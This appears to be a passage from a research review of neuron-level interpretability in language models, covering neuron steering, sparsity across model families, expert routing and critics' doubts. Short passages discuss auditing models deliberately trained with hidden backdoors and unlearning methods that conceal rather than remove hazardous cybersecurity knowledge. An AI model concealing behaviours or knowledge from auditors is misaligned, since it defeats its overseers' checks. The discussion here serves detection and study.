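Researchers steer with a neuron by adding its output vector to the residual stream. The result is impressive because this method can use only the directions that neurons already write to, while trained methods can use any direction. However, the result shows only that the direction is useful, not that the neuron normally controls the behaviour, since the model may rarely activate the neuron in that way or may cancel its effect. In the detection results, the classifier can combine many neurons, so its advantage suggests that single neurons capture only some of the model's information about harmful text.

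Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, in models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden faults, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger). The comparison helped an auditor find these faults. The fine-tuned models mostly reused functions their neurons had learned in the original training, so descriptions of the original neurons are still useful for a new version of a model.

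A further case study examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and analyzing the neurons helped to show how.

A much smaller project, *do we need sparsity afterall*, tried steering and comparisons across prompts on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B without training an SAE. It concludes that a sparse set of features helps but isn't strictly necessary for limited causal explanations.

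### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

The share of neurons fell with size in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose:

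| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the criterion, which is stricter for larger models. They have a lower loss to begin with, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount. It is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This difference is unlikely to account for a 20-fold increase.

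The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model also leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When inneratom-ai counted all of the shared expert's neurons as kept, the share rose to about 18%. (A shared expert with 512 neurons would give this result, because 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512.) When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit, still a smaller share than any of the dense Gemma models needed.

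The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only dates to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in dates, even if it would have responded to many other things. To check for this, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router. Neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting of tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not apply to Goodfire's findings.

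### What counts as one job

Much of the disagreement is about how to count a neuron's jobs. Cammarata says his Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One person could call this a single job, "the Titanic and its era", while another could count three. He also found that many of the neuron's supposedly unrelated jobs were cases where "boat" was the next word. The tool had not revealed the connection because it analyzed only the preceding text.

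Cammarata argues that the exact count matters less than why things share a neuron. Researchers can study neurons directly if things always share one because they are related, but if the mixtures are arbitrary, they can't learn much from knowing that a neuron responds to both A and B.

People can find a relation between almost any two things once they know they are supposed to be related. For example, "Colorado" and "Tornado" share an ending but hardly any meaning. A fair test would show raters pairs that each contain a main role and a secondary role. In some pairs both roles would come from the same neuron, and in others they would come from different neurons. Raters would judge which roles belong together. If they couldn't tell the real pairs from the mismatched ones, the relations would be little evidence about the neurons.

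Evidence from watching a neuron develop during training is more convincing than relations found between its activating inputs afterwards. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that they gradually came to respond to inputs related to those they already responded to. The same approach could settle cases in language models that seem to count against his explanation, recursive generalization, such as the Pythia neuron that is active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". If that neuron came to respond to the two phrases separately, without intermediate inputs linking them, recursive generalization would not explain it.

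Judging neurons by their effects avoids some of these arguments. The "John" neuron has one role by this standard, however its inputs are interpreted. But a neuron that promotes a common word such as "the" would also have one role, and knowing that role would explain very little about why the neuron was active.

### Whether weak activations matter

Both Goodfire studies find that strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones. Researchers can ignore the weak ones if they are mostly noise, but many small contributions can add up. If 500 neurons each add 0.02 to a word's score, together they raise it by 10 points, more than a single strong neuron that adds 5.

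The pruning experiment tests this directly, and on average the weak activations don't matter much. But an average can hide large effects on a few tokens. If the loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If that rise were spread evenly over only 2% of tokens, the loss on each of those would rise by 2.9. This would lower a correct token's probability from 80% to about 4%, which could ruin a calculation or a chain of reasoning.

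Tigges and colleagues report restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, the usually weak ones that occur when a neuron's gate and up values are both negative. Keeping only the strongest activations had evidently removed something the reasoning depended on.

Bushnaq's objection to SAEs applies here too. Suppose that 1.7 of a loss of 2.0 is unavoidable, and that the remaining 0.3 shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.15. A 2.9% rise in loss, or 0.058, would then make the model equivalent to one trained with about a third of the compute. This calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that the rise isn't negligible. The drop in equivalent compute would still be smaller than Bushnaq's estimate for inserting a single SAE, even though Tigges and colleagues pruned every layer.

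### Whether sparse means understandable

A model that uses few neurons per token could still be impossible to follow. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for every token. Even if each neuron had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read all the descriptions, and they wouldn't show how the neurons interact.

The right number depends on the purpose. The model needs that many neurons to keep its whole prediction almost intact, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 to explain the choice between two verb forms. But the communities that Shilov and colleagues found suggest that researchers can currently use small groups of neurons to explain mostly simple behaviours, such as completing a common phrase.

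Several critics doubt that labelling neurons leads to an understanding of the model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. He also complained that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

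Hilton's figure of 0.01% and Cammarata's figure of 90% are compatible, just as a reader can know what almost every word in a foreign text means and still be unable to follow its argument. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some people have taken his claims too far.

The choice of text affects all of these results. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one of the main reasons for studying a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen before. Descriptions that work on ordinary web text may fail there. The post suggests testing them on text where neurons might behave differently:

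- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- glitch tokens
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later training
- prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The post also proposes a simple standard: an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. Pointing to a Titanic neuron that is active on a text about the Titanic doesn't meet this standard. The hidden behaviours that Shone and Dunlap's auditor found come closer, because a prompt without the trigger doesn't reveal the backdoor.
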